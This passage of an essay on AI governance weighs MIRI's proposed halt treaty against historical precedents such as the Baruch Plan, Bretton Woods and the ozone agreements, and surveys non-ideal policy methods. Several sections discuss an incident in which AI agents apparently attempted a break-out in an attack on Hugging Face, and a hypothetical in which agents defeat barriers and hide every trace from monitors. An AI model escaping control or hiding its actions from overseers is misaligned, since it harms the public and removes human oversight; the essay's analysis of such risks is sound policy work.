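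Rost's scale for rating existing arrangements can also help assess a complete plan. He rates legitimacy as "strained" where an arrangement has a contested democratic basis or delegates power to non-democratic actors. MIRI's council would probably get that rating, since one of its two members is a one-party state. Leaving China out would improve the rating but defeat the treaty's purpose, because the halt would not bind Chinese developers. On accountability, most treaty members would answer to the council, which has the powers Rost requires of an independent forum. The United States and China would have no such forum to answer to, which Rost's scale counts as failing.

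Rost also discusses theories on which an authority can be legitimate without being democratic. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people have reason to obey an authority when following its directives helps them do what they already have reason to do. A patient can rely on a good doctor without understanding the medicine, but needs to know the doctor's record. A new AI agency would have no record. On Raz's theory, nobody could establish its legitimacy from the text of a treaty, however well drafted, and its founders would do better to give it modest powers and add to them as it proved reliable. This conflicts with plans that need full powers from the first day, especially if dangerous models are likely to arrive soon.

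Rost cites David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge gives someone the right to give orders. People who write complete plans for AI are especially likely to make this mistake because they usually know far more about the danger than the people who would live under the plans.

### Who benefits, who decides and who is left out

The questions philosophers ask about just institutions also apply to AI, though much of the theory around them doesn't. Anyone can ask them about a treaty, a statute or a company's promise without first agreeing on a perfect society, and asking them reveals things that a calculation of risk would miss.

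MIRI's halt would have the side effect of benefiting companies that already owned models above the training limit. They could keep selling access to those models, protected from new competitors for as long as the halt lasted. The openly released models would limit this advantage, but probably not remove it. Governments could tax the extra profits or require cheap access for hospitals and schools. Neither measure would raise the risk of a catastrophe, but a planner who looked only at risk would have no reason to include them.

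The question of who decides applies equally to small measures. Congress or a federal agency could have a public body choose the auditors for the companies in the White House accord, while the companies kept paying for the audits. This modest change to a voluntary scheme would take one important decision away from the firms being audited. Supporters of a halt and supporters of minimum standards could both want it.

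People in countries with no frontier developers are most often left out. A worldwide disaster would harm them as much as anyone, but they have no seat in the dialogue between Washington and Beijing. The alert channel between the two governments leaves them out too. If an American model escaped and shut down hospitals in Brazil, Washington would have to improvise a way to tell Brasília, even though it would have a dedicated line to Beijing. The two governments could agree to pass each alert to any country whose systems were under attack. They could do this with a list of telephone numbers and someone on duty to call them, without creating a new institution.

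## What happened to earlier plans for institutions that did not yet exist

Earlier plans offer some evidence on whether it helps to design institutions before anyone can build them. After the Second World War, American officials planned a world authority for atomic energy, and British and American economists planned one international body for money and another for trade. In the 1980s, diplomats agreed to protect the ozone layer before they agreed on any limits on the chemicals that damage it. The European Union passed rules for high-risk AI before engineers had written the standards that firms would follow. Historians have studied the older cases closely and still disagree, often about what would have happened without the plan.

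### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to plan international control of atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, led its consultants, who finished their report by March. They did not believe inspection alone could work, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a United Nations body that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could keep power stations and peaceful research under licence. Anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would hold all of them if the system collapsed.

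President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry than the original plan had and added harsh penalties. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The five permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto the punishment, because Baruch thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its own only after the whole system was working.

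Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In November, Stalin approved a further proposal for permanent international inspection bodies under the Security Council. A Soviet physicist had warned that Moscow seemed to oppose any verification, according to David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center. On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, according to a history by OSTI, part of the US Department of Energy. The commission stopped work in 1949,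 and the General Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

Both proposals required one side to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union had to reveal its uranium and its plants early, which would have given the Americans a list of targets. Under Gromyko's, the United States had to give up its bombs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the side going first loses 10 if the other backs out and gains 5 if the other carries on. Going first makes sense only if the chance that the other side carries on is above 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or 67 per cent. Smaller steps need less trust. If the first step risked a loss of only 1 for the same gain, the required chance would fall to 17 per cent. But it is hard to reveal a factory's location in small steps, and nobody can take the information back.

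Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because several causes would each have been enough. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb and expected to hold a monopoly for years. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any international control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

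Historians disagree more about the Americans' sincerity. Shane Maddock thinks Baruch may have designed his plan as propaganda. Others point to his vanity (he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal report) or to his wish to protect the United States if the Soviets cheated. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the earlier report, which suggests that Baruch's changes did some damage. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported at the time that many delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic". Baruch spent much of his effort on this clause, which gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse and was worth little even to the Americans. As the commerce secretary Henry Wallace argued in 1946, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it had a veto.

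The plan didn't slow the arms race, since both countries kept working on bombs throughout the talks. It probably didn't block a smaller agreement in 1946 either, because Stalin opposed foreign inspectors of any kind.

The plan's effect on later institutions is harder to judge. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. It inspects nuclear sites but does not own the world's mines or plants. According to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, the 1946 report had rejected the methods the agency now uses. Geologists had also found by the 1950s that uranium was much more common than Oppenheimer's group believed, so owning every mine was no longer practical. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted the agency's inspections, while the five that had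 tested nuclear weapons by 1967 kept their weapons. If the agency's board finds a violation, it reports to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies. In 2024, Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea.

Summerscales argues that the Baruch Plan significantly shaped both the IAEA and the treaty. Roehrlich, in *Inspectors for Peace*, emphasises the unprecedented cooperation between the superpowers that founded the agency. Both claims can be true, but the cooperation explains more. The 1946 plans made people familiar with the idea of an international staff that could enter nuclear sites, but the agency was possible because Washington and Moscow had changed what they wanted. Its design also left out the Baruch Plan's central idea.

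Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests, as a lesson for AI, that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. For nuclear weapons, that was true by 1957 but is less clear for 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Partial measures became easier when satellites, seismic stations and air samples let each side monitor the other from outside. This suggests that better monitoring did more for nuclear agreements than a better charter would have.

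### Bretton Woods

In 1941, John Maynard Keynes of the British Treasury and Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury began separate drafts of a postwar monetary system. Both wanted to prevent a return to the 1930s, when countries devalued their currencies against one another and restricted foreign payments. Keynes proposed a clearing union, in effect a bank for central banks. Countries short of foreign money could overdraw their accounts, up to a total of about $26 billion. Both overdrawn countries and those with large, lasting surpluses would pay charges. White preferred a smaller fund of at least $5 billion that members would pay into beforehand.

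The two governments published their drafts in 1943, and their experts agreed on a joint statement in April 1944. That July, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and finished the agreements for the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in three weeks. The Fund had $8.8 billion, much closer to White's figure than to Keynes's, and surplus countries paid no charge. Congress approved both institutions in July 1945, and the Fund began lending in 1947.

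Bretton Woods is the clearest of the five cases in which a plan guided what followed, but historians disagree about whose plan it was. Benn Steil's *The Battle of Bretton Woods* (2013) describes White outmanoeuvring a nearly bankrupt Britain. G. John Ikenberry thinks that Britain shaped the system in ways that its power alone would not predict, and Richard Toye quotes him with approval in *The International Trade Organization*. Eric Helleiner's *Forgotten Foundations of Bretton Woods* (2014) gives more credit to officials from Latin America and other poorer regions, who wanted the institutions to support development.

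The Fund's rules depended on a European recovery that had not yet happened. They assumed that people could freely exchange one currency for another to pay for trade. The drafters knew that countries ruined by war could not allow this yet, so Article XIV let members keep their currency controls during a transition. But when the United States lent Britain $3.75 billion after the war, it required Britain to make sterling convertible in July 1947, years before the Fund's own rules would have. People rushed to exchange pounds for dollars, and Britain had to restore its controls after five weeks. American officials had imposed a rule meant for a recovered economy too early.

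Most of Western Europe did not make its currencies convertible until the end of 1958. Until then, American aid under the Marshall Plan and a European Payments Union did much of what people had expected the Fund to do. The fixed exchange rates lasted only until the early 1970s, but the Fund survived by lending to countries in debt crises, which had been a much smaller part of its original job. In 1990 the Fund still resembled what Keynes and White had planned more closely than the monetary system around it did.

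### The trade organisation that never opened

The planners also wanted a trade body, which would have been the third institution alongside the Fund and the Bank, according to the WTO's *The GATT years*. During the war, the British economist James Meade drafted a plan for a "commercial union" to accompany Keynes's clearing union. By the end of 1945, British and American officials had agreed on proposals for an International Trade Organization (ITO). Delegates from 18 countries discussed a draft charter in London in 1946. A year later, 23 countries met in Geneva, and 56 then met in Havana.

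The charter grew at each meeting. The poorer countries, which were a majority at Havana, wanted to restrict imports while they built up their own industries. A delegate from El Salvador asked for "unequal treatment for unequally developed countries". Britain wanted to keep favouring trade with its empire and to postpone some obligations until its economy had recovered. American companies wanted protection for their foreign investments and thought the terms their negotiators obtained were too weak. The final *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* (1948) had nine chapters, covering employment, economic development, cartels and commodity agreements as well as tariffs.

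Fifty-three countries signed the conference's final act in March 1948, but most waited for the United States before ratifying. In Washington, protectionists attacked the proposed organisation as a superstate, while business groups that favoured free trade complained that the charter allowed too many exceptions. The economist William Diebold blamed this "unholy alliance" for the charter's failure in *The End of the ITO* (1952), and Toye thinks Diebold's explanation still holds. Toye adds that the charter's main supporters had left the State Department, and that the Korean War took up Congress's time from June 1950. That December, the administration announced that it would not seek ratification.

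In May 1948, Clair Wilcox, one of the American negotiators, told a private audience that the charter would stop other countries from doing many things they wanted to do, but would not stop the United States from doing anything it intended. This argument might have appealed to Congress, but he could not use it publicly because the other governments would have heard it too, and they would ratify only if they thought they had got a good deal. A plan covering many subjects and many countries has to appeal to all those countries at once, and an argument that wins over one may put off the rest.

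Part of the plan survived because negotiators had taken it out of the charter. Countries had agreed to cut tariffs at Geneva in 1947 and did not want to wait for the ITO to protect those cuts. According to the U.S. Department of State, they turned the charter's chapter on commercial policy, with some additions, into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They applied it provisionally from 1948 and expected the charter to replace it. Article XXIX, as given in the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *Analytical Index of the GATT*, forbids ITO members to use the GATT to block any provision of the charter. The provisional agreement lasted 47 years, until the WTO opened in 1995. The WTO describes itself as an updated form of the body that failed in 1948.

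The charter guided the trade rules directly by supplying the text. It may also have delayed a proper organisation. The GATT had little administrative structure of its own, since the ITO was supposed to provide it. Countries could ignore the GATT's procedure for settling disputes, whereas the charter would have let them take a dispute to the International Court of Justice for a binding ruling. But the charter's ambition was not the only obstacle, since Congress also did not approve a much smaller organisation that governments drafted in 1955 just to run the GATT.

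Opinions differ on what the world lost without an ITO. Global Issues' *Havana Charter's Progressive Trade Vision Subverted* (2018) criticises the end of the charter's promise of full employment and industrial development. The historian Kristina Minkova thinks that the GATT largely made up for the damage to American prestige, and that the worst result was greater international tension, which a trade organisation could have eased. Toye suggests an ITO might have attracted poorer countries, which saw little benefit for themselves in the GATT, but he considers this speculative because the charter's signatories interpreted many of its provisions so differently.

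The chapter on tariffs could survive alone because two countries that cut tariffs for each other benefit even if nobody has agreed about cartels. The atomic plan could not be divided this way, because an authority that owned half of the world's uranium mines would not have prevented anyone from building a bomb with the other half. Before publishing a plan, drafters can ask which articles would still do some good if governments rejected the others. A register of chips would pass this test more easily than a ban on research that only some countries enforced.

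### The ozone agreements

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments began negotiating in the early 1980s but could not agree on limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had largely banned CFC sprays and wanted others to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its manufacturers little because they had spare capacity.

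In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research, exchange of information and general cooperation but set no limits on any ozone-depleting chemical. They also agreed to keep negotiating a protocol that would set limits. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole.

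The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The United States had opened the talks by asking for an eventual cut of about 95 per cent. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and members agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The protocol did not yet have a fund to help poorer countries, and it left the procedure for dealing with violations to later meetings.

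The members of the Montreal Protocol later added parts that the 1987 treaty lacked. In London in 1990, they set up a fund and agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the date to 1996 and adopted a permanent procedure for violations. These changes were essential, since atmospheric scientists calculated that ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising under the 1987 cuts alone.

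The Montreal Protocol required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. Members could then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, provided that the majority accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The new limits bound all members without another round of ratification. By contrast, either the United States or China could block any lasting change under MIRI's draft treaty.

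Nobody had a complete plan in 1985, though some governments had the distant aim of ending the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole affected the outcome. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that it did not influence the talks, because scientists had not yet established its cause. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin argues that it changed the mood even though negotiators officially set it aside. If Litfin is right, the crisis mattered, and governments already had a schedule of meetings in place when it came.

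The ozone talks had advantages that many others lack. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. Diplomats copied the sequence for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The United States never ratified Kyoto, Canada withdrew, and world emissions kept rising. Starting small and adding parts later works only if the members have a reason to add them.

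### Europe's high-risk rules and the American audit laws

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Much of it concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow a person to oversee the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most of these systems, and a year later for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

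The Act states the duties in general terms, and legislators left the technical detail to the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, both the company and the official who inspects it have to work out what counts as adequate data or sufficient oversight. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by the spring of 2025, but the committees needed more time. Several governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. In 2026, the EU postponed the two sets of duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

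The Act's rules for general-purpose models faced the same problem. The Commission had independent experts write a code of practice in less than a year, and companies could use it to show compliance until standards existed. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The code was enough to keep these rules on schedule, while the part of the Act without a stopgap slipped by 12 to 16 months.

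It is too early for historians to judge the law, but it clearly started work that nobody had been doing at that scale. A public authority commissioned standards from the committees and set a deadline, though the committees missed it. When deadlines are missed, companies learn to wait. Suppose that preparing early costs a company €1 million more than preparing late, and that being unprepared on the day would cost it €3 million. It should prepare early only if it thinks the chance that the deadline will hold is above one third. Every postponement lowers its estimate, and a company that spent the money for August 2026 now appears to have made the worse choice than a rival that did nothing. The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties when the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible. That would have tied the start of the duties to the standards they depended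 on, but it would also have given companies that sit on standards committees a reason to work slowly.

Two American states are dealing with a similar gap over auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of AI developers from 2028, although no established profession of AI auditors exists yet. California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors, which customers and officials could use to see who claims to be able to do this work. Neither measure settles what a competent audit of a frontier model consists of.

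By contrast, when Congress in 1933 required companies that sold shares to the public to hire independent auditors, it could rely on a profession that New York had begun licensing in 1896. Illinois has allowed much less time for an auditing profession to develop. If auditors can't agree by 2028 on what to test and how, the state will have to accept poor audits or follow the EU and postpone the requirement. Even so, a firm date probably encourages people to enter the profession, which an open-ended intention to require audits would not.

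### What five cases cannot show

These five cases are too few to show how often plans for missing institutions succeed, and the rate depends on what counts as success. If the planned institutions must have opened roughly as designed and on time, only Bretton Woods qualifies. If an early text or aim need only have influenced later institutions, every case except the AI Act's high-risk rules might qualify.

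Even if the five plans were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5 to 72 per cent on the strict count, and from 28 to 99 per cent on the loose one. But the sample is not random, because these plans are well known for producing something large or failing dramatically, while hundreds of others have been forgotten. The five are also not independent. Much the same group of British and American officials planned both the Fund and the ITO, and the sterling crisis that followed from the plan for the Fund weakened Britain's support for the ITO.

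Zaidi and Dafoe handle this problem sensibly. They treat the atomic case as a single observation and recognize that one large shock could have changed the outcome, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They therefore put less weight on how it ended than on how officials formed beliefs, misread each other and made choices. Used this way, the cases can show how a plan might help or fail, but not how likely either is.

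### Ready plans in a crisis

MIRI wants its draft to be ready in case leaders suddenly change their minds. In 1982, Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for having plans ready. In a crisis, he wrote, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around."

History gives the argument some support. Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is extremely disruptive and international politics is in upheaval. Both conditions held in 1946, when the United States offered, at least on paper, to give up the atomic bomb. Bretton Woods is a better example because governments adopted the plan. A world economic conference had failed in 1933, when countries had the same problems but were less willing to cooperate. By 1944 they were willing, and Keynes and White had been drafting plans for almost three years.

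The Bretton Woods conference needed only three weeks largely because British and American experts had already settled their main differences. The Baruch Plan was also a finished proposal, but Americans wrote it, an American rewrote it in a few months, and the Soviet government first saw the final version when the public did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from nuclear history, cites a related warning that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. If readiness depends on how far rivals have worked through their differences, a rough outline that American and Chinese officials had argued over for a year would be readier than a polished treaty written by one side's researchers.

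The cases also show that drafting is rarely the slowest step. Oppenheimer's group needed about two months to write the most detailed atomic plan of its time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis serious enough to change leaders' minds has a 30 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years. If it happens, governments adopt a good agreement 20 per cent of the time when a full draft exists, and 15 per cent when officials have to write one in a hurry. Having the draft raises the chance of a good agreement by 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.15), or 1.5 percentage points. That would easily justify paying a few researchers for a year, but not passing up a useful law today to wait for the crisis.

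The gap between the two figures would be wider for anything that takes longer to prepare than a crisis lasts. Officials can write treaty articles in weeks, but they can't design tamper-resistant chips, train inspectors or agree on technical standards that quickly. If a treaty needs these and nobody has prepared them, leaders may sign it and then find that it can't take effect on time, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

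People also take bad plans more seriously in a crisis. While Acheson and Baruch were proposing international control, American generals, newspaper columnists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell discussed threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the decision not to do so partly to a public tired of war. After an AI disaster, governments would probably have several plans to choose from, perhaps including a military takeover of the leading laboratories or a race to build a stronger model first. A detailed treaty could give cautious officials something to propose instead, but its drafters could not control which articles survived. In a panic, governments might adopt the articles permitting force well before anyone had hired inspectors.

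## Guidance without a complete target

A government without a draft treaty it trusts still has to decide what to do this year. Sen would have it compare its options, but he said less about where good options come from or how to choose when nobody can predict their effects. Philosophers and AI researchers have developed four ways of choosing that don't start from a complete plan. A government can shift its policies in the direction new circumstances call for, trace a known failure to its causes and repair it, prefer reforms that make later reforms easier, or prepare society to absorb shocks.

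### Directions instead of destinations

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assumed, without arguing for it, that superintelligence would arrive this century, and asked how governments should change their priorities in that case. Dafoe's 2018 agenda called for research on ideal governance, but this paper describes no ideal. Readers keep their own values and work out how far the special circumstances of superintelligence should change their present position.

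Suppose someone now gives an aim, such as economic equality, an amount of emphasis *X*. In the special circumstances *Y*, they should give it *f*(*X*), where *f* depends on *Y*. In the simplest case, *f* adds the same amount to everyone's *X*, so a socialist and a libertarian both move towards equality but remain far apart. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical name for a map with an arrow at every point. It works only if the adjustments follow some pattern. They admit that if every ideology needed its own adjustment, *f* would be no more than a "lookup table".

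They group their recommendations under four headings:

- Efficiency: put more effort into safety, avoid needless delay and disorder, and have a way to stabilise the world if cooperation is about to fail disastrously.
- Allocation: share the gains with everyone exposed to the risk, spend a little of a much larger economy on many cheap good causes, and limit sudden shifts of wealth and power.
- Population: prevent the mistreatment of AI systems that may be able to suffer, and plan for minds that can copy themselves quickly.
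- Process: give decisions to people with wisdom and technical understanding, who can act fast and adapt old rules.

The recommendation to share the gains shows how they derive an arrow:

1. The transition to superintelligence carries some risk of destroying humanity.
2. Everyone alive bears that risk, whether or not they agreed to it. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI.
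3. Fairness requires people who expose others to a risk to compensate them.
4. If the disaster happens, nobody will be left to compensate, so the payment has to come if things go well.
5. So anyone who cares about fairness should support sharing AI's gains more widely than they would share the gains of an ordinary technology.

This argument can persuade some people whom the usual case for foreign aid does not. Someone who thinks, like Nagel, that a state does not owe foreigners economic equality can still accept that it owes them something for endangering them. The argument would not persuade someone who gives fairness no weight.

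The argument doesn't determine how much people should receive, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 1 per cent and the loss to each person counts as $1 million. A payment *B* that people receive only if all goes well is fair when 0.99*B* = 0.01 × $1 million, which makes *B* about $10,100. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the total is $77 trillion, close to the $81 trillion that Bostrom and colleagues give for world output in 2017. If the risk is 10 per cent, the total is eleven times as large. A legislator who accepted the argument might therefore support anything from a modest fund for poorer countries to a claim on most of the AI industry's future profits.

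Recommendations that give only a direction can also conflict. Under process, Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to impose worldwide rules much faster than they can negotiate treaties. Under allocation, they want to prevent power from becoming too concentrated. A government that gained this speed without any new checks would be following one recommendation but might make the world more dangerous, as in other cases of the second best. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest an alternative, slowing AI development until ordinary decision-making can keep up. But they leave concrete policies to later research, so an official still has to find an option that moves far enough in several directions at once.

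### Diagnosing a failure and repairing it

Elizabeth Anderson starts with an existing problem and does not need a picture of a perfectly just society to identify it. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), she examines the continuing segregation of black and white Americans, traces its causes and the harm it does, and argues for integration as the remedy.

In *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory*, Wiens turned a similar idea into a method for designing institutions. He rejects the "ideal guidance approach", in which philosophers specify the principles of fully just institutions and reformers then try to realise them. He proposes institutional failure analysis instead. His dissertation, *Engineering Global Justice* (2011), bases the evaluation of institutions on a detailed understanding of the processes that produce bad outcomes, and argues that philosophers who neglected the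 causes of global poverty went wrong.

The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious case for this method, but people disagree about what caused it. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), most of the AI safety community blames a failure of alignment, in which the agents pursued aims their developer did not intend, while most cybersecurity practitioners blame OpenAI for skipping basic precautions.

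An analyst may not have to choose. An accident like this happens only if agents attempt a break-out, barriers fail, and staff miss it until too late. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chances of these in one large test are 20, 10 and 50 per cent. The chance of an accident is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. Halving any of the three halves it, so the analyst can pick whichever is easiest to halve. Kapoor and Narayanan think that is control, which covers the barriers and the monitoring, and they say known control methods would have prevented the attack.

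If agents became capable enough to defeat any barrier and hide every trace, the last two chances would rise to 100 per cent and the risk of an accident to 20 per cent. Developers could then reduce that risk only by making agents less likely to attempt a break-out, so the diagnosis of one accident may be of little help in preventing the next.

Analysts also have to decide how far back to trace the causes. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) traces them beyond the laboratory to competition between companies, which leaves none of them willing to slow down first. Rodriguez says OpenAI released its model Astra after outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Better barriers would not remove the pressure to compete.

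The method's main weakness is that it needs a failure to study. Investigators have learned a lot from plane crashes because there have been many and the rest of the world survived each one. Nobody can examine the causes of a catastrophe that has not happened, so analysts have to assume that smaller accidents have similar causes.

### Reforms that make later reforms easier

Barrett would judge a reform partly by whether it leaves society better at finding and correcting its mistakes, though he would not use a distant ideal as a guide. The 1985 ozone convention is a good example because it promised further talks.

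Such reforms are worth more when people can undo them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks licences for frontier training are equally likely to do 10 units of good a year or 10 units of harm. A permanent law has an expected value of zero over ten years. A law that expires after two years unless legislators renew it also has an expected value of zero for those two years, but by then legislators know whether it works and renew it only if it does. That gives it a one-in-two chance of doing 10 units of good a year for eight more years, so its expected value is 40 units. The whole gain comes from the expiry date, because the government's initial forecast is the same in both cases.

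The gain is smaller if a bad law is hard to repeal. Companies that hold licences may favour a rule that keeps out competitors. If they had a 50% chance of getting a harmful law renewed, the expected value would fall from 40 units to 20.

Governments can also try different rules in different places. Some American states could require audits of AI developers while others relied on reports of accidents, and researchers could compare the results. But serious accidents are rare. If one group of states averaged four a year and the other two, it would take nearly six years for the expected gap to become statistically significant by the usual standard. If near misses were ten times as common and followed the same pattern, the same test would take about seven months. Requiring developers to report near misses would therefore make other experiments more useful.

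*Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law and AI, applies similar reasoning to governments. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will change the world within ten years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that it is deeply uncertain what the technology will be able to do. It concludes that governments should build capacity that would help in many scenarios. Hiring technical staff is a good example, because a government needs them to judge whether a licence or treaty is necessary, and to write or negotiate one if it is.

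The weakness of this approach is that keeping options open takes time. A government that waits for its trial results is choosing to let companies continue in the meantime, and some options may disappear while it learns.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. Resilience means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when harm occurs. They argue that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

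Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords, is an example. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing department from a thief. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff who know what to look for. These also work against criminals who don't use AI.

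They sort policies by whether they would help under both views of AI. Accident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more expertise in government would help in either case, so they call these "no regret" policies. Other policies, such as encouraging developers to publish open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously while becoming better prepared to change course.

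They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few actors through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that falling training costs will make it impractical to monitor data centres. Restrictions would also leave many businesses dependent on the same few models, so attackers could use one flaw to attack many of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

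Invented scores, relative to doing nothing, show both the appeal of the "no regret" policies and the trouble with the name:

| Policy | If AI develops like earlier technologies | If superintelligence arrives soon |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, defences and expertise | +3 | +2 |
| Wide release of open models | +5 | −50 |
| Halt to frontier training | −10 | +50 |

The policies in the first row are safe in either case, but a government that adopted them instead of a halt and then faced superintelligence would have gained 2 units when it could have gained 50. They are better understood as a minimum, since governments can adopt them alongside almost anything else. The second row is harder to reconcile with readiness to change course, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

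With these scores, a halt beats the first row if the chance of superintelligence arriving soon is above about 21 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this calculation. They say estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' figures can vary by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust any particular number, but governments still have to choose. A government with these scores that declines to halt is acting as if the chance were below about 21 per cent.

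Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised part of their position. In May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they discussed the downsides of extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on what companies may release, and asked why governments had been reluctant to invest in resilience. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They now want urgent action on cyberattacks, legal liability for what a company's agents do, and standards for how AI companies run themselves.

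These changes bring them closer to Amodei's position on next year's policy, though their general view of AI has changed less. They still reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and would identify specific dangers and defend against each.

### Errors that nobody survives

Diagnosis, experiment and resilience all rely on people surviving their mistakes and having enough time to notice them, learn and recover. The strongest objection to all three is that people may not survive a mistake with superintelligence or have time to learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has long argued that people will have to control the first dangerously capable system on the first attempt, because they will not get another if it escapes control.

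Some people also think there is little time left. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists have hardly examined where such claims come from. The complaint is fair, since working on AI doesn't by itself make someone good at predicting human extinction. But a lack of scrutiny doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

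Whether trial and error can work depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast the danger grows. Suppose the risk of an irreversible catastrophe is 10 per cent this year. If people learn enough to halve it every year, the total risk over ten years is 19 per cent. If AI improves so fast that their learning only keeps the yearly risk constant, the total is 65 per cent. If the first year's risk is only 1 per cent and then halves annually, the total is about 2 per cent. Someone who expects the last case can reasonably rely on trial and error, but someone who expects either of the others will want to slow AI down first.

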